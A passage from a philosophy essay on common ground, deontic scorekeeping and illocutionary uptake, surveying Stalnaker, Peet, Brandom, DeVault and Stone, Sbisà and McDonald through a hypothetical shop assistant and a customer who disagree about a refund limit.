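A context is *close enough* to being nondefective if the differences do not affect any issue that arises. Suppose one woman knows that Jones has won an election and wrongly assumes that her friend knows it too. If they talk only about gardening, the mistake does no harm. But if the result is urgent news and she doesn't mention it, her friend may conclude that she hasn't heard it either.

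By this standard, the customer and the shop could have been close enough for years. She might have believed the refund limit was $200 while the shop's limit was $50, and asked for and received refunds of $30 and $45. Those exchanges would not have revealed the difference, and neither would a request for $300, which exceeds both limits. The difference matters only when she asks for an amount between the two limits, such as $120.

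### When nobody corrects the mismatch

Peet thinks defective contexts are common and often persist. In a *transparently* defective context, at least one participant notices the mismatch but cannot or will not correct it. In an *opaquely* defective context, nobody notices it.

A correction can fail because the listener interprets it using the assumption it was meant to correct. Peet discusses the trial in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, in which Tom Robinson, a black man falsely accused of rape, tells an all-white jury that he felt sorry for his accuser. The jurors cannot imagine a black man feeling sympathy for a white woman, so they take him to be claiming superiority over her. Peet thinks that if he tried to explain what he meant, they would not believe him. Something similar, though far less serious, could happen to the assistant. If the forum post had also claimed that the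 assistant always refuses at first, the customer would take "I can only refund $50" as the expected bluff and ask again.

At other times people would rather not correct each other. Peet imagines a friend who exaggerates his exploits and says, "when I climbed El Capitan I used a kilo of chalk." A listener who doubts that he ever climbed it may change the subject, or play along until the friend asks what the listener was doing at the time. Peet calls this *partial accommodation*. It avoids a quarrel, but the friend still thinks his story has been accepted. This counts against Stalnaker's third premise, because people also talk to get on with each other, and may care about that more than about being understood. Sales staff have obvious reasons to do the same. "Let me see what I can do" promises the customer nothing, but it leaves her belief about the limit unchanged.

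Listeners' silence can even make a mistaken speaker more confident. Peet borrows Sanford Goldberg's example of scientists who present a finding at a prestigious conference and reasonably become surer of it when no one objects. He compares this to Ishani Maitra's example of a man who shouts abuse at an Arab woman in a crowded subway car while the other passengers say nothing. Like the scientists, the man may reason that somebody would have objected if he were wrong, and conclude that many of the passengers agree with him, or at least respect his right to say such things. Peet denies that the passengers have accepted the man's views or his authority, since any of them might reject his views if pressed. Here he disagrees with Langton, who holds that speakers can gain authority when others go along with them.

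The same thing can happen with permissions. A tenant remarks that her new dog will love the garden, and the landlord, who wants to avoid an argument, talks about the weather. She leaves thinking he has agreed to the dog, although he doesn't think he has agreed to anything.

Opaque mismatches can arise because people understand the same words slightly differently. Peet adapts an example from Tyler Burge about Betsy, who thinks that a person can have arthritis in the thigh. Someone tells her, "I'm pain-free other than the arthritis in my lower extremities." The speaker means to rule out a painful thigh, but Betsy still thinks the thigh might hurt, and neither of them notices the difference. Permissions can be misunderstood in the same way. The shop and its assistant might agree on the words "refunds up to $50" while one means $50 per item and the other $50 per order. They would discover the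 mismatch if a customer returned two $40 kettles from one order, because only the per-item limit would allow a full refund.

Peet considers the reply that people could allow for such differences by taking a vaguer message from what they hear. He doubts that most people ever think to do this. Even if they did, the speaker and the hearer would have to make the message vaguer in exactly the same way, which is hard without knowing how the other uses the words.

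### What is left of the argument for permissions

Peet also considers a more charitable reading, on which Stalnaker meant only that defective contexts usually correct themselves when people are cooperating and aim to communicate. Peet thinks this claim is too weak to justify ignoring defective contexts, because few conversations have only that aim. He admits that Stalnaker never said we could ignore them.

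The weaker claim is still useful. If a clerk and a manager both want the clerk to do only what the manager allows, a single question will usually settle a disagreement once they notice it. But the other premises are less reliable for permissions. People can disagree about a permission and still communicate successfully. The assistant understands what the customer wants, and the customer would understand a refusal. Some people also have no motive to clear up the disagreement. A teenager who takes "don't be late" to allow midnight may prefer not to ask. And there may be little in the conversation to reveal the disagreement until someone uses the permission, when it may be too late.

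Peet also thinks that how much agreement is "close enough" depends on the function of the communication, such as giving consent or issuing a command. A rough understanding is enough for a chat about a friend's bad knee, but the surgeon needs to know which knee the patient has agreed to have operated on.

A more basic problem would remain even if all four premises were true. Stalnaker's argument gives people a reason to come to presuppose the same thing, but as the martini example shows, what they presuppose need not be true. If the assistant went along with the customer's $200 limit, their context would no longer be defective, but the actual limit would still be $50. To correct a mistake about a permission, people have to agree on what the person with standing has actually allowed.

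### People who never meet

The customer and the shop cannot easily correct each other, because they never talk. Stalnaker explained changes in common ground through *manifest events*, which everyone present recognizes have happened. If the lights go out while two people are sitting together, it immediately becomes common belief between them that this has happened. The customer's message is manifest only to her and the assistant, and the instructions are manifest only to the shop and the assistant. The shop therefore receives none of the customer's clues about what she presupposes during the chat.

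It is not obvious that a shop and an unknown customer can have common ground. Semeijn (2019), in *Common ground*, argues that the usual definitions require beliefs about particular people, so they do not apply when one participant is unacquainted with another. Ray Monk wrote a biography of Wittgenstein, and it seems to be common ground between him and his readers that Wittgenstein was Austrian. But Monk has no beliefs about Semeijn, who is one of those readers. Conversely, the recipient of an anonymous love letter does not know who wrote it, and in double-blind peer review neither the author nor the reviewer knows who the other is.

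Even acquainted people may fail to recognize each other. In a review of Stalnaker's *Context*, the linguist Craige Roberts discusses Mark Richard's story of a woman in a phone booth who is talking to a man on the phone while watching a man wave at her, without realizing they are the same man. In Stalnaker's later theory, common ground depends on how the participants identify each other, so these two people can have different common grounds at the same time. A customer could make the opposite mistake and take the assistant for the shop itself. She would then treat anything the assistant went along with as something the shop had agreed to.

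Semeijn offers two ways to extend common ground to strangers, based on a distinction that goes back to the medieval philosopher Abelard. On the *in sensu composito* definition, Monk needs only a general belief that "the reader", whoever that is, accepts that Wittgenstein was Austrian. The *in sensu diviso* definition depends on what he would believe about each reader if he were acquainted with that person.

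The two definitions give different results for Thea, an architecture blogger whose nephew Nick reads her blog but is too shy to tell her. In one post she mentions that *The Sims* was originally designed as an architecture simulator. She believes that her readers now know this, but she does not believe that Nick does. It is therefore common ground between Thea and Nick on the *composito* definition but not on the *diviso* one. Semeijn tentatively prefers the *composito* definition, because Thea could refer to "that architecture simulation game" in her next post and expect her readers to understand.

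This definition also suits shops, which write their terms for customers in general. If the shop had published its $50 limit and the customer had read it, the limit could be common ground between them, even if the manager was her neighbour and did not know that she shopped there.

Neither definition produces agreement in the actual case, because both still require everyone to accept the same proposition, and the shop and the customer accept opposite ones about the $120. The assistant is the only one in contact with both. If the shop lets it disclose the limit and the customer believes it, they will all be in something like w2, where the refund is not permitted and everyone accepts this. The shop would not have to hear about the conversation, since it already assumed that everyone accepted its limit. But the assistant cannot bring about w1 by agreeing with the customer, because the refund would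 be permitted only if someone asked the shop and the shop said yes.

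## Brandom: every participant keeps score on every other

Stalnaker called a conversation defective if the people in it take different things for granted, but the American philosopher Robert Brandom treats such differences as normal. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), he describes speakers as *deontic scorekeepers* ("deontic" means concerning duty and permission). Each speaker keeps track of what everyone in the conversation, including herself, has to answer for and has a right to say or do. These records need not match, and nobody keeps an official one.

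Brandom wanted to explain what gives sentences their meaning, so permissions are a side issue in his book. His account still fits the refund case closely, because the shop, the assistant and the customer each keep their own record of what the assistant may do.

### Commitments and entitlements

In Chapter 3 of the book, Brandom builds the score from two statuses. A *commitment* is something a speaker has to stand by, and an *entitlement* is something she has the right to claim or do. A speaker who makes up the time of the last train and announces it is committed to the claim without being entitled to it. If she has read the timetable but said nothing, she is entitled to make the claim but not yet committed to it.

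Brandom held that these statuses exist only because people treat each other as having them. One of his examples is the old English custom of "taking the queen's shilling", in which a man enlisted by accepting a coin from a recruiting officer. A man who didn't know what the coin meant might deny that he had enlisted, but the army would still treat him as a soldier and punish him for leaving.

A scorekeeper has to separate what a person *acknowledges* from what she has *undertaken*. Reinikainen explains in *Brandom and the Pragmatist Quest for Semantic Objectivity* that each scorekeeper in effect keeps two lists of everyone else's commitments. One contains the commitments the person would admit to, and the other contains those the scorekeeper thinks she has taken on, including whatever follows from her words. If she says that grass is green, the scorekeeper will also hold her to the claim that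 grass is coloured.

What follows from a speaker's words depends partly on what else the scorekeeper believes. Suppose the customer says the assistant may refund $120. A listener who thinks only the shop can authorize refunds will take her to be committed to the claim that the shop authorized this one, but a listener who thinks the law requires the refund will not. The two listeners now have different records of her commitments, even though they heard the same sentence.

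Brandom recognizes three relations between claims:

- *Commitment-preserving*: anyone committed to "Milan is east of Turin" is also committed to "Turin is west of Milan".
- *Entitlement-preserving*: anyone entitled to claim that a match is dry and well made is normally entitled to claim that it will light when struck.
- *Incompatible*: anyone committed to "The pen is on the kitchen table" is not entitled to claim that the kitchen has no table.

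An assertion changes the score through these relations. Labinaz (2018), in *Brandom's deontic scorekeeping model and the assertive family*, sets out what a scorekeeper does when somebody asserts something. When the customer writes that the refund is allowed, the assistant would

1. add this claim to the commitments it attributes to her,
2. add what follows from it, such as that the shop's instructions permit refunds above $50,
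3. check whether the new commitment removes an entitlement it had given her earlier, as it would if she had just said that the shop never refunds more than $50,
4. credit her with whatever is supported by the claims to which she is already entitled, and
5. look for good arguments for the new claim among the other things she is committed and entitled to.

The last step turns up nothing, because she hasn't mentioned the forum post or given any other reason.

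### Scores for each person, kept by each person

In the passage on scorekeeping (pages 180 to 187), Brandom adopts Lewis's baseball analogy but drops the single score. A separate score is kept *for* each participant, because people have different commitments and entitlements, and *by* each participant, so everyone has their own version of all the scores. He calls this practice "doubly perspectival".

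Baseball keeps a separate total for each team, but both totals go on one scoreboard. In a conversation between *n* people, each person keeps a separate record of every participant, including themselves, so there are *n*² records. Two people have four between them, and the three parties to the refund case have nine.

| Whose record | Of the shop | Of the assistant | Of the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
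| The shop's | Entitled to set the limit and to object to a $120 refund | Entitled to refund up to $50 | Entitled to ask for a refund, like any customer |
| The assistant's | Entitled to set the limit and to object to a $120 refund | Entitled to refund up to $50 | Entitled to ask for $120, but has not shown that she is entitled to call it allowed |
| The customer's | Entitled to set the limit, but not to object to a $120 refund | Entitled to refund up to $200 | Entitled to ask for $120 and to call it allowed |

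Everyone agrees that the shop sets the limit. The customer has made one mistake, about the amount, but it makes all three of her entries wrong: what the assistant may do, what the shop may complain of, and how good her own position is.

The grid also mixes two sorts of entitlement. The assistant's is an entitlement to act, here by paying out money, while the customer's is an entitlement to make a claim. A person can have good grounds for a false claim, and Brandom relies on this in his account of knowledge. On his account, to say that somebody knows something is to attribute a commitment to her, attribute an entitlement to that commitment, and undertake the same commitment oneself.

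The assistant can attribute a claim to the customer and treat her as entitled to it without endorsing it. Suppose someone on the shop's telephone line had told her that the refund limit was $200, and she had explained this in the chat. The assistant could then record that she was entitled to call the refund allowed, even though she was mistaken, and that it was not itself entitled to pay.

### Permissions that nobody has questioned

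A speaker can become entitled to a claim by inferring it from other claims to which she is entitled, or by deferring to somebody else who has made it. Both routes lead to a regress, because the other claims and the other person's entitlement need support too. Brandom answers the regress with a *default-and-challenge* structure. People let anybody make some claims without giving a reason, and the entitlement stands until somebody properly challenges it. The challenger may in turn have to justify the challenge, since otherwise anyone could undermine any claim by repeatedly asking "How do you know?"

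The simplest way to challenge a claim is to assert something incompatible with it. If the assistant replies "I can only refund $50", the customer has to give a reason, defer to someone, or withdraw the claim. Someone who cannot back up a challenged claim may go on believing it, but others can no longer use it to support their own claims.

Deference works because, as Labinaz describes it, a speaker who asserts something lends it her authority and licenses others to assert it too. This is the closest the model comes to a theory of authorization, and it explains the customer's position fairly well. By writing that the limit was $200, the stranger licensed his readers to repeat it. Their repeating the figure adds no support for it, however many of them do so. If the assistant asks the customer how she knows, she can refer the question to the stranger. If he cannot justify the figure, she loses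 her entitlement to it, along with everyone else who relied on him.

A licence to repeat a claim about refunds does not authorize anyone to issue a refund, just as the neighbour's news about dogs was not permission to keep one.

So when nobody has questioned a believed permission, the default at most entitles the believer to go on saying that the permission exists. Even that depends on which claims people accept without support. Listeners rarely ask for evidence that there is a table in the kitchen, but a bank clerk will ask for evidence if a stranger says she is allowed to withdraw money from her neighbour's account. A claim about how an assistant may spend a shop's money seems closer to the bank case.

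Silence also means little if the people with a reason to challenge a claim could not hear it, as the shop could not during the chat. The assistant could hear the claim, so its silence might encourage the customer, much as silence encouraged the speakers in Peet's examples.

Brandom's model gives the wrong party the advantage when one of them has to keep its reasons secret, because entitlement in the model depends on how people assess each other's reasons. Suppose the shop forbids the assistant to reveal its instructions, and the customer asks how it knows that the limit is $50. The assistant has an excellent reason but cannot give it. It is entitled to the claim on its own record, but on hers it has failed to answer a fair challenge.

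### Entitlement is not the same as permission

Brandom encourages reading "entitled" as simply "permitted", because he writes that commitment and entitlement correspond to the traditional notions of obligation and permission. He also suggests that commitment and entitlement can be defined in terms of each other, as obligation and permission can. Being obliged to do something means not being permitted not to do it, so being committed to do something would mean not being entitled not to do it.

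Laurier (2009), in *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, argues that this cannot be right. Whatever a person is obliged to do, she is permitted to do. But a person can be committed to something without being entitled to it, as the man who invented the train time was. Now suppose that every commitment were an obligation and every permission an entitlement. We would get the chain

commitment → obligation → permission → entitlement

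and every commitment would bring an entitlement with it, which Brandom denies. At least one end of the chain has to go. Laurier finds the last step implausible anyway, since being entitled seems to require a reason, and people are permitted to do many things that they have no reason to do. A library permits its readers to read novels backwards.

The proposed definition has its own difficulty with people who have incompatible commitments. Suppose the assistant carelessly promises the customer $120. It is now committed to paying her and, under the shop's instructions, committed to not paying her. By the definition, each commitment rules out entitlement to the other, so the assistant would be entitled to neither. Yet Brandom accepts that someone with incompatible commitments may still be entitled to one of them, and in this case not paying is the obvious candidate.

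Even when entitlement is only a matter of having reasons, it comes in different strengths. In Laurier's match example, someone who knows that the match is dry has a reason to think it will light, so she is *prima facie* entitled to say so. If she also knows that the match is extremely cold, she has a reason to think it won't light, and may not be entitled *all things considered*. Laurier also distinguishes *conditional* from unconditional entitlement. Someone who merely supposes that the match is dry is conditionally entitled to say that it will light, meaning she would be entitled to say so if she were entitled to the supposition.

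The customer's entitlement is conditional in this sense. If she were entitled to claim that the limit is $200, she would be entitled to claim that a $120 refund is within it. Her arithmetic is correct, but she isn't entitled to the premise. If the forum post gave her some reason to believe the premise, her entitlement would be *prima facie*, and the written instructions would outweigh it for anyone who could read them.

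Laurier was asking whether Brandom had explained his basic terms clearly enough to build a theory of meaning on them, and a defender could say that "correspond" was meant loosely. But the ambiguity is serious for questions about authorization, because "I am entitled to think that you may" can be true when "you may" is false. If one word covers both, it is easy to mistake a good reason to believe that someone has permission for the permission itself.

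### If nobody keeps the official score

With nine records and no master copy, the obvious worry is that nobody is simply right. The refund is allowed on the customer's record and forbidden on the shop's, and there may seem to be no way to settle which is correct.

Brandom retells an old joke about how three baseball umpires call balls and strikes. The first says he calls them as he sees them, the second says he calls them as they are, and the third says they aren't anything until he calls them. The third umpire's attitude makes some sense for an official whose decision is final, but in most conversations nobody has that authority. If every speaker took his attitude, none of them could be mistaken about anyone else's commitments.

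Brandom replies that people can keep score well or badly. A scorekeeper can overlook what somebody said or fail to see what follows from it, and others can criticize her for this. Their criticism can be criticized too. He doesn't give the community as a whole the last word, so even if many customers believe the forum post, that doesn't settle the matter against the shop. He writes that all perspectives share a difference between what is correct and what someone takes to be correct, but that they share only "the structure, not the content".

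The customer's view has this structure too. She thinks the limit is $200, but she doesn't think her belief makes it so. If she were shown the instructions, she would presumably say she had been wrong all along, not that the limit had just dropped.

Brandom supports the point with what he calls objectivity proofs. They are meant to block two inferences, where *p* is any claim:

- from *p* to "I claim that *p*", which would make the speaker know everything, and
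- from "I claim that *p*" to *p*, which would make her incapable of error.

For Brandom, two claims have the same content only if they are incompatible with exactly the same claims. "The limit is $200" and "The customer claimed that the limit is $200" therefore differ in content. "The customer was never born" is incompatible with the second but not with the first, since the shop could have had that limit without her. The two claims also need different support. Her message can prove beyond doubt that she claimed the limit was $200, but it gives her no evidence about the limit.

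Reinikainen accepts that the proofs show something, but not as much as Brandom needed. He distinguishes three levels of objectivity that a norm can have:

- It is *attitude-immanent* if the whole community cannot be mistaken about how to apply it. Brandom's examples are social norms, such as those for greeting gestures.
- It is *attitude-transcendent* if the whole community can be mistaken.
- It is *properly objective* if the world of objects helps to determine how to apply it.

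The proofs establish only the middle level. They show that everyone could be wrong, but not what would make anyone right. They are compatible with a demon having fixed the right answers, and also with there being no right answers.

Bernd Prien tried to close the gap with a norm that obliges speakers to repair incompatible commitments. Suppose someone believes that everything sour turns litmus paper red, and then tastes something sour that turns it blue. She has to give up a belief, and Prien takes this to show that the world determines what follows from what. Reinikainen replies that people could be under this obligation even if the world did not determine which commitments are incompatible. He thinks Brandom needs *conceptual realism*, the view that the world has a conceptual structure in which objects cannot have incompatible properties, much as speakers ought not to hold incompatible commitments.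 Brandom defended this view in later books, but *Making It Explicit* gives no independent argument for it.

Permissions are probably an easier case than acids. A community seems to settle what counts as giving permission, much as it settles what counts as a greeting. If shops and their staff all treat written instructions as binding, it is hard to see how they could be wrong about that. But whether a particular instruction allows $50 or $200 depends on what somebody wrote, and everybody could be wrong about it, for example by misremembering. To explain the mistake, we need only the instruction itself, not a theory of the structure of the world.

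This lets us compare the records in the refund case. The customer's record traces back to a stranger who had no say over the limit, and the assistant's traces back to the shop, which did. By the standards all three share, the customer's record is worse, and the $120 refund is not permitted. The comparison would be much harder if they disagreed about the standards. If, for example, the customer thought a popular belief about a shop's policy was binding on the shop, Brandom could offer only more of what he calls the "messy retail business" of weighing one claim against another.

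### Guesses, hints and grants of permission

The customer might have been less sure and written "I guess you're allowed to do this". Labinaz argues that Brandom's model does not account well for such remarks. Apart from assertions, it covers deferrals, disavowals, queries and challenges, all of which serve assertion in some way. The three relations between claims either hold or don't, so a speaker is either fully committed or not committed at all.

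If a speaker says that the red pen is on the kitchen table, a listener can ask "How do you know?" and can repeat the claim to others. If she says that the pen is *probably* there, the suitable question is "What makes you think so?", and the listener can pass on only a hedged version. Labinaz considers whether "The pen might be on the table" is a full assertion of a weaker claim, which needs less support. He answers that this approach won't work for "I guess" or "I suppose", and that Brandom leaves it unclear what the weaker claim would commit anyone to. In his own alternative, based on Austin, a speaker can separately weaken her claim to know, her commitment, or her show of belief.

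Mistakes about permission often start when someone drops a hedge. If the stranger had written "I guess the limit is $200", he would not have licensed anyone to state that limit as a fact. The customer would then have overstepped by writing "You're allowed to do this", even before anyone checked the instructions.

Giving permission is a bigger problem for the model than guessing. When the shop says that the assistant may refund up to $50, a scorekeeper can easily add that entitlement to the assistant's score. But the default-and-challenge structure does not explain how the shop created the entitlement. "How do you know?" is a suitable challenge to someone reporting a limit, but it doesn't apply to the shop when it sets the limit, because the shop needs no evidence for the figure and may have picked $50 because it is a round number. The challenge that could undermine the permission is "What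 gives you the right?", which concerns the shop's standing.

Rebecca Kukla and Mark Lance have extended Brandom's approach. According to Labinaz, they identify a speech act by who is in a position to perform it and whose statuses it changes, and either may be everyone or only particular people. Anyone with the evidence can make an ordinary assertion, which licenses anyone to repeat it. The shop's permission is particular in both respects, because only the shop can give it and it doesn't cover the assistant of the shop next door.

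### Separate lists beside a shared record

Some linguists keep a list of commitments for each speaker without giving up the common ground. Christine Gunlogson, in *True to Form* (2003), used such lists to explain why a sentence with the word order of a statement can serve as a question. If the customer writes "You can refund $120", she commits herself to that claim, but if she writes "You can refund $120?", with a rising tone, she treats the assistant as the one committed to it. The rising version would have suited her better, since it leaves the matter to the assistant, which has seen the instructions.

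Donka Farkas and Kim Bruce's *On Reacting to Assertions and Polar Questions* (2010) adds a *Table*, which holds whatever is under discussion, to the common ground and each speaker's list of public commitments. An assertion puts its content on the speaker's list and on the Table. If the other person accepts it, it moves from the Table into the common ground. If she denies it, the two lists conflict, and the speakers have to resolve the conflict or agree to disagree.

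After the customer's message, the claim that the refund is allowed is on her list and on the Table. Acceptance is the normal next step, so if the assistant asked for her card number without objecting, the claim would enter the common ground. If the assistant replied "I can only refund $50", the claim would stay on her list but would not enter the common ground. Her list shows who is answerable for a claim that never became shared, which the common ground alone would not.

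Farkas and Bruce's model has lists for each speaker, but it assumes that the speakers agree about what is on them, so it still differs from Brandom's grid. If the customer misreads the assistant's "I can't refund $120" as "I can", she and the assistant will have different ideas of what is on the assistant's list. Recording that difference requires a second set of lists, kept by her. The shop has no list because it has said nothing in the chat.

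Antonsen (2018), in *Scorekeeping*, argues that the two traditions need not compete. He outlines a way to model the score on which an assertion both proposes to add information to the common ground and commits the speaker. It is useful to have both effects because the customer's message can fail as a proposal and still succeed as a commitment. The assistant can keep the $200 limit out of the common ground and also ask her where she got it. Neither effect accounts for the shop's instruction, which, like the manager's "You may take Friday off", creates the permission it states.

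## When permission or refusal is given but not recognized

A shop can send an instruction that its assistant misreads or never receives, and a person can say no to someone who takes it for a joke. Theorists disagree about whether such acts take effect. Some hold that each move in a conversation changes a public record, whatever anyone believes about it. Others hold that permitting, ordering and refusing require the other person's recognition, and that without it the act either fails or becomes a different act.

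### Chess by email

The computer scientists DeVault and Stone (2006), in *Scorekeeping in an Uncertain Language Game*, compare a conversation to a game of chess played by email. Two ambitious players might keep track of the pieces in their heads instead of on a board, and one or both may forget that a knight has been captured. There is still a correct position, determined by the starting position and the moves they have sent each other. If they disagree about it, they can check the emails.

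The state of the game at time t, written cₜ, records whose turn it is, where each of the 32 pieces stands (or that it has been lost), and a little history, such as whether certain pieces have ever moved. A move a changes this state in a fixed way:

cₜ₊₁ = update(a, cₜ)

The players' beliefs do not appear in the formula. This is close to Lewis's definition of the score by rules, which he accepted for baseball but doubted would work for conversation. DeVault and Stone think it does work for conversation, and that a speaker's intentions help determine which move he made, but nobody's later beliefs about the move make any difference.

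DeVault and Stone's main example comes from COREF, a computer system that works with a person to pick out shapes on a screen. One participant, the director, says "the target is a diamond", meaning a rhombus like those on playing cards. The other, the matcher, thinks he means a jewel and says "ok". On their view, the record now includes the fact that the target is a rhombus, so the director is right about the record and the matcher is wrong. If the record contained only what the two participants mutually believe, it would contain nothing about the target's shape, and both would be wrong, since each thinks they have agreed on one.

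The director next says "the diamond is red". There is no red jewel on the screen, so the matcher can tell that something has gone wrong. She assumes that his remark made sense given the true record, and infers that "the diamond" refers to the rhombus. DeVault and Stone argue that the mutual-belief view cannot explain this repair so simply. On that view, she would discover only that they had no mutual belief about the shape, which doesn't tell her what "the diamond" refers to.

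The same problem arises if she was unsure from the start. Suppose she thought there was a 60% chance that he meant the jewel and a 40% chance that he meant the rhombus. If the record is objective, she can give its two possible states those probabilities and revise them when he mentions the colour. But suppose the record consists of mutual beliefs and she has decided to believe that he meant the jewel. She then knows that they don't mutually believe he meant the rhombus, because she doesn't believe it herself. So before he mentions the colour, she has already given the correct answer, the rhombus, a probability of zero and assigned the other 40% to their having no mutual belief about the shape.

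### A refund limit that the assistant misreads

The same thing can happen with a permission. One Wednesday, the shop writes to its assistant, "Your refund limit goes up to $150 next Friday." The shop means Friday of the following week, nine days away, but the assistant takes it to mean the Friday two days away and replies, "Understood."

| | If moves fix the record | If the record is mutual belief |
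|---|---|---|
| What the record says | The new limit starts in nine days | Nothing about when the new limit starts |
| What the shop thinks it says | The new limit starts in nine days (right) | Both believe it starts in nine days (wrong) |
| What the assistant thinks it says | The new limit starts in two days (wrong) | Both believe it starts in two days (wrong) |

If a customer asks for $120 this Friday, the assistant will think it is allowed to pay her, but on the public-record view it isn't. If the shop writes on Thursday, "Use the old limit for Monday's returns", the assistant can work out which Friday the shop meant, much as the matcher did when she heard that the diamond was red.

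The example also shows where the comparison with chess fails. Old emails settle an argument about chess because a properly written move has only one meaning. The shop's "next Friday" fits both dates. The right one depends on what the shop meant, which the assistant cannot look up. DeVault and Stone reply that an observer can work out people's intentions from how their words fit the task. That is plausible for shapes on a screen, but with permissions, relying on intentions favours whoever wrote the message. A careless shop would be right about the record even if the assistant's reading was reasonable, and a dishonest one could lie about which Friday it had meant.

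### What stays off the record

Speakers sometimes keep things off the record deliberately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing the philosopher Elisabeth Camp among others, describes a driver stopped for speeding who says he is in a hurry and asks whether there is any way to settle things right now. He and the officer both know that he is offering a bribe, but he has avoided committing himself to the offer. Stalnaker explained such cases by saying that people can mutually believe something that is not common ground, because one of them isn't prepared to acknowledge it. According to the encyclopedia, this contradicts his own account, on which mutual belief is enough for common ground.

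People can also hint at permission. A manager who doesn't want to openly approve a large refund might tell her clerk, "I won't be checking the receipts tonight." They both know what she means, but if the owner complains, she can deny that she permitted anything and let the clerk take the blame. A record that leaves out hints would support her denial.

Matthew Stone later developed a strict view of this kind with Ernie Lepore, on which only the conventions of language determine what goes on the record. Simons (2016), in *Convention, Intention, and the Conversational Record*, argues that this view leaves out too much. In one of her examples, one person suggests lunch and another answers, "I have to finish this grading." The first person's reply, "Oh well. Maybe next time," makes sense only if the second has declined, but by convention the second person's words are only about grading. Many refusals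 are like this, and a strict record would show the invitations as unanswered.

Simons also points out that people can let a misunderstanding stand. She imagines saying of a mother of twins at a children's birthday party, "I don't know how Emily manages it." Another parent thinks she means the hostess, who is also called Emily, and praises her parties. Simons is only making conversation, so she carries on about the hostess. On Lepore and Stone's view, her first remark still put the mother of twins on the record, although this no longer affects what anyone says. A shop could also notice that its assistant had started using the $150 limit a week early and decide that it didn't mind. The assistant would then have permission, but only because the shop, which has the standing to give it, had let the mistake pass.

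Some moves are also not public. Both chess players see every email, but COREF's conversations include *tacit* actions, which one participant takes without the other knowing. For example, a user who asks "you mean a diamond jewel?" has tacitly started a clarification, and COREF has to infer this from the question. Tacit actions do little harm when two people are cooperating to find a shape. They would be more worrying if an authority took them, because it could forbid something without giving anyone a way to find out. In the refund case, the shop's instructions are in the record, but the customer cannot read them.

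### Sbisà: effects that rest on agreement

Austin called acts such as promising, ordering and permitting *illocutionary acts*, because people perform them in speaking. He thought they require *uptake*, meaning that the hearer understands what the speaker said and what kind of act it was. For example, he thought a speaker has not warned anyone if nobody hears the warning.

Marina Sbisà (2014) gives the hearer a larger role. In *The Austinian Conception of Illocution and its Implications for Value Judgments*, she argues that these acts change people's rights and obligations, and that such changes depend on the participants agreeing that they have happened. She thinks a right or an obligation, unlike a stone, cannot exist without some kind of agreement that it does.

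The agreement is usually tacit, and it holds by default if nobody signals disagreement. A worker who obeys a command without hesitation has agreed that he was obliged to. A worker who protests at being obliged has also agreed, since he would otherwise have nothing to protest. But a worker who ignores the command and doesn't worry about it may never have taken it as a command.

Sbisà also allows that when a speaker's words leave it unclear what kind of act she is performing, a plausible interpretation that nobody contests can settle the question. If the same goes for unclear dates, the assistant could have made its reading of "next Friday" correct by asking "So from the day after tomorrow?" and getting no objection. Instead it replied "Understood", and the shop couldn't object to a reading it hadn't heard.

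Sbisà discusses a disturbing consequence of her view. If rights depend on agreement, a child whom everyone treats as having no rights seems to have none. Nobody ever makes this child a promise, gives her permission or apologizes to her, and nobody treats anything she says as a promise or an order. Sbisà replies that judgments about justice can be correct or incorrect whatever people agree on, so the group is wrong if it thinks it is treating the child justly. But Sbisà would rather say that people ought to attribute human rights to the child than that the child already has them.

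The reply allows outsiders to condemn the group, but the child might want to make the stronger claim that the group is violating rights she has now. The reply also helps less with ordinary permissions. Justice may require people to recognize a child's rights, but it does not determine whether a shop's refund limit is $50 or $150. If the shop and the assistant disagree about the limit, there is no agreement to settle it and probably no independent truth about justice to appeal to.

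### McDonald: who decides what a speaker has done?

In 1952 two teenagers, Christopher Craig and Derek Bentley, tried to burgle a London warehouse. A policeman was holding Bentley when Bentley shouted "Let him have it, Chris!" Craig shot that officer in the shoulder and then shot another dead. The court decided that Bentley had been urging Craig to shoot, and Bentley was hanged in 1953. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction in 1998.

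McDonald (2020), in *Your word against mine*, asks what Bentley did if he meant that Craig should hand over the gun and Craig misunderstood. She compares two theories of uptake, and later added one of her own:

- On the *ratification theory*, the speaker's intention determines which act the words could perform, and the hearer's recognition determines whether they perform it. Bentley tried to order Craig to give up the gun, and failed.
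- On the *constitution theory*, the hearer's interpretation can turn the words into an act that the speaker never intended. Bentley urged Craig to shoot.
- On the *collaboration theory*, the speaker and the hearer determine the act by reaching an agreement about it. Bentley probably did neither thing, since Craig fired before they could agree on anything.

McDonald's main argument against the constitution theory concerns *normative powers*, which are abilities to change what people may or must do by choosing to change it.

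1. To promise, order or permit is to exercise a normative power.
2. Anyone who did one of these things unintentionally would therefore be exercising a normative power unintentionally.
3. Nobody can do that, because exercising a normative power is by definition an act of will.
4. So nobody can promise, order or permit unintentionally.

The man who took the queen's shilling and enlisted without knowing it is an awkward exception to the third step. McDonald replies that the law can give people obligations regardless of what they intend, and that she is concerned only with ordinary conversation. She also sets aside marrying and christening, which the philosopher P. F. Strawson thought did not need uptake. These exceptions matter for authorization because a landlord's formal notice or an employer's written instructions may be more like a christening than an ordinary conversation.

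The collaboration theory comes from McDonald (2021), in *Reimagining Illocutionary Force*. On this theory, an utterance is an order, for example, if and only if

- the hearer communicates to the speaker that she interprets it as an order, and
- the speaker then communicates to the hearer that she accepts this interpretation.

McDonald illustrates this with two colleagues of equal rank. Alex tries to order Zoe to bring her a coffee, and Zoe, thinking it is a request, says "Sorry, I can't right now!" If Alex answers "That's okay", she has made a request after all. If she answers "I wasn't asking", she has not made a request, but she may not have given an order either, because Zoe may not think Alex has the authority to give one. Saying nothing usually counts as accepting the other person's interpretation. But suppose Zoe only nods, thinking that Alex has made a request, and Alex takes the nod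 as a response to an order. They then have no agreement about what Alex has done, and McDonald thinks she has neither made a request nor given an order.

The assistant's "Understood" is like Zoe's nod. If the theory covers what an instruction says as well as what kind of act it is, the shop has not yet raised the limit for either Friday.

Speakers can exploit the need for their agreement. In another version of the story, Zoe says "Please don't boss me around like that" and Alex insists that it was only a request. If Zoe doesn't accept this, they have no agreement, so Alex has not given an order. McDonald accepts this but adds that Alex is still to blame for using words that Zoe could reasonably take as an order. That may be enough for Zoe. But suppose a manager tells a clerk "go ahead" and later claims to have been thinking aloud. The clerk needs to have had permission, and it doesn't help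 him much that the manager is to blame for misleading him. Under the collaboration theory, he should say "So I'll pay her now?" and give the manager a chance to object before he pays.

### Geurts: no commitment without acceptance

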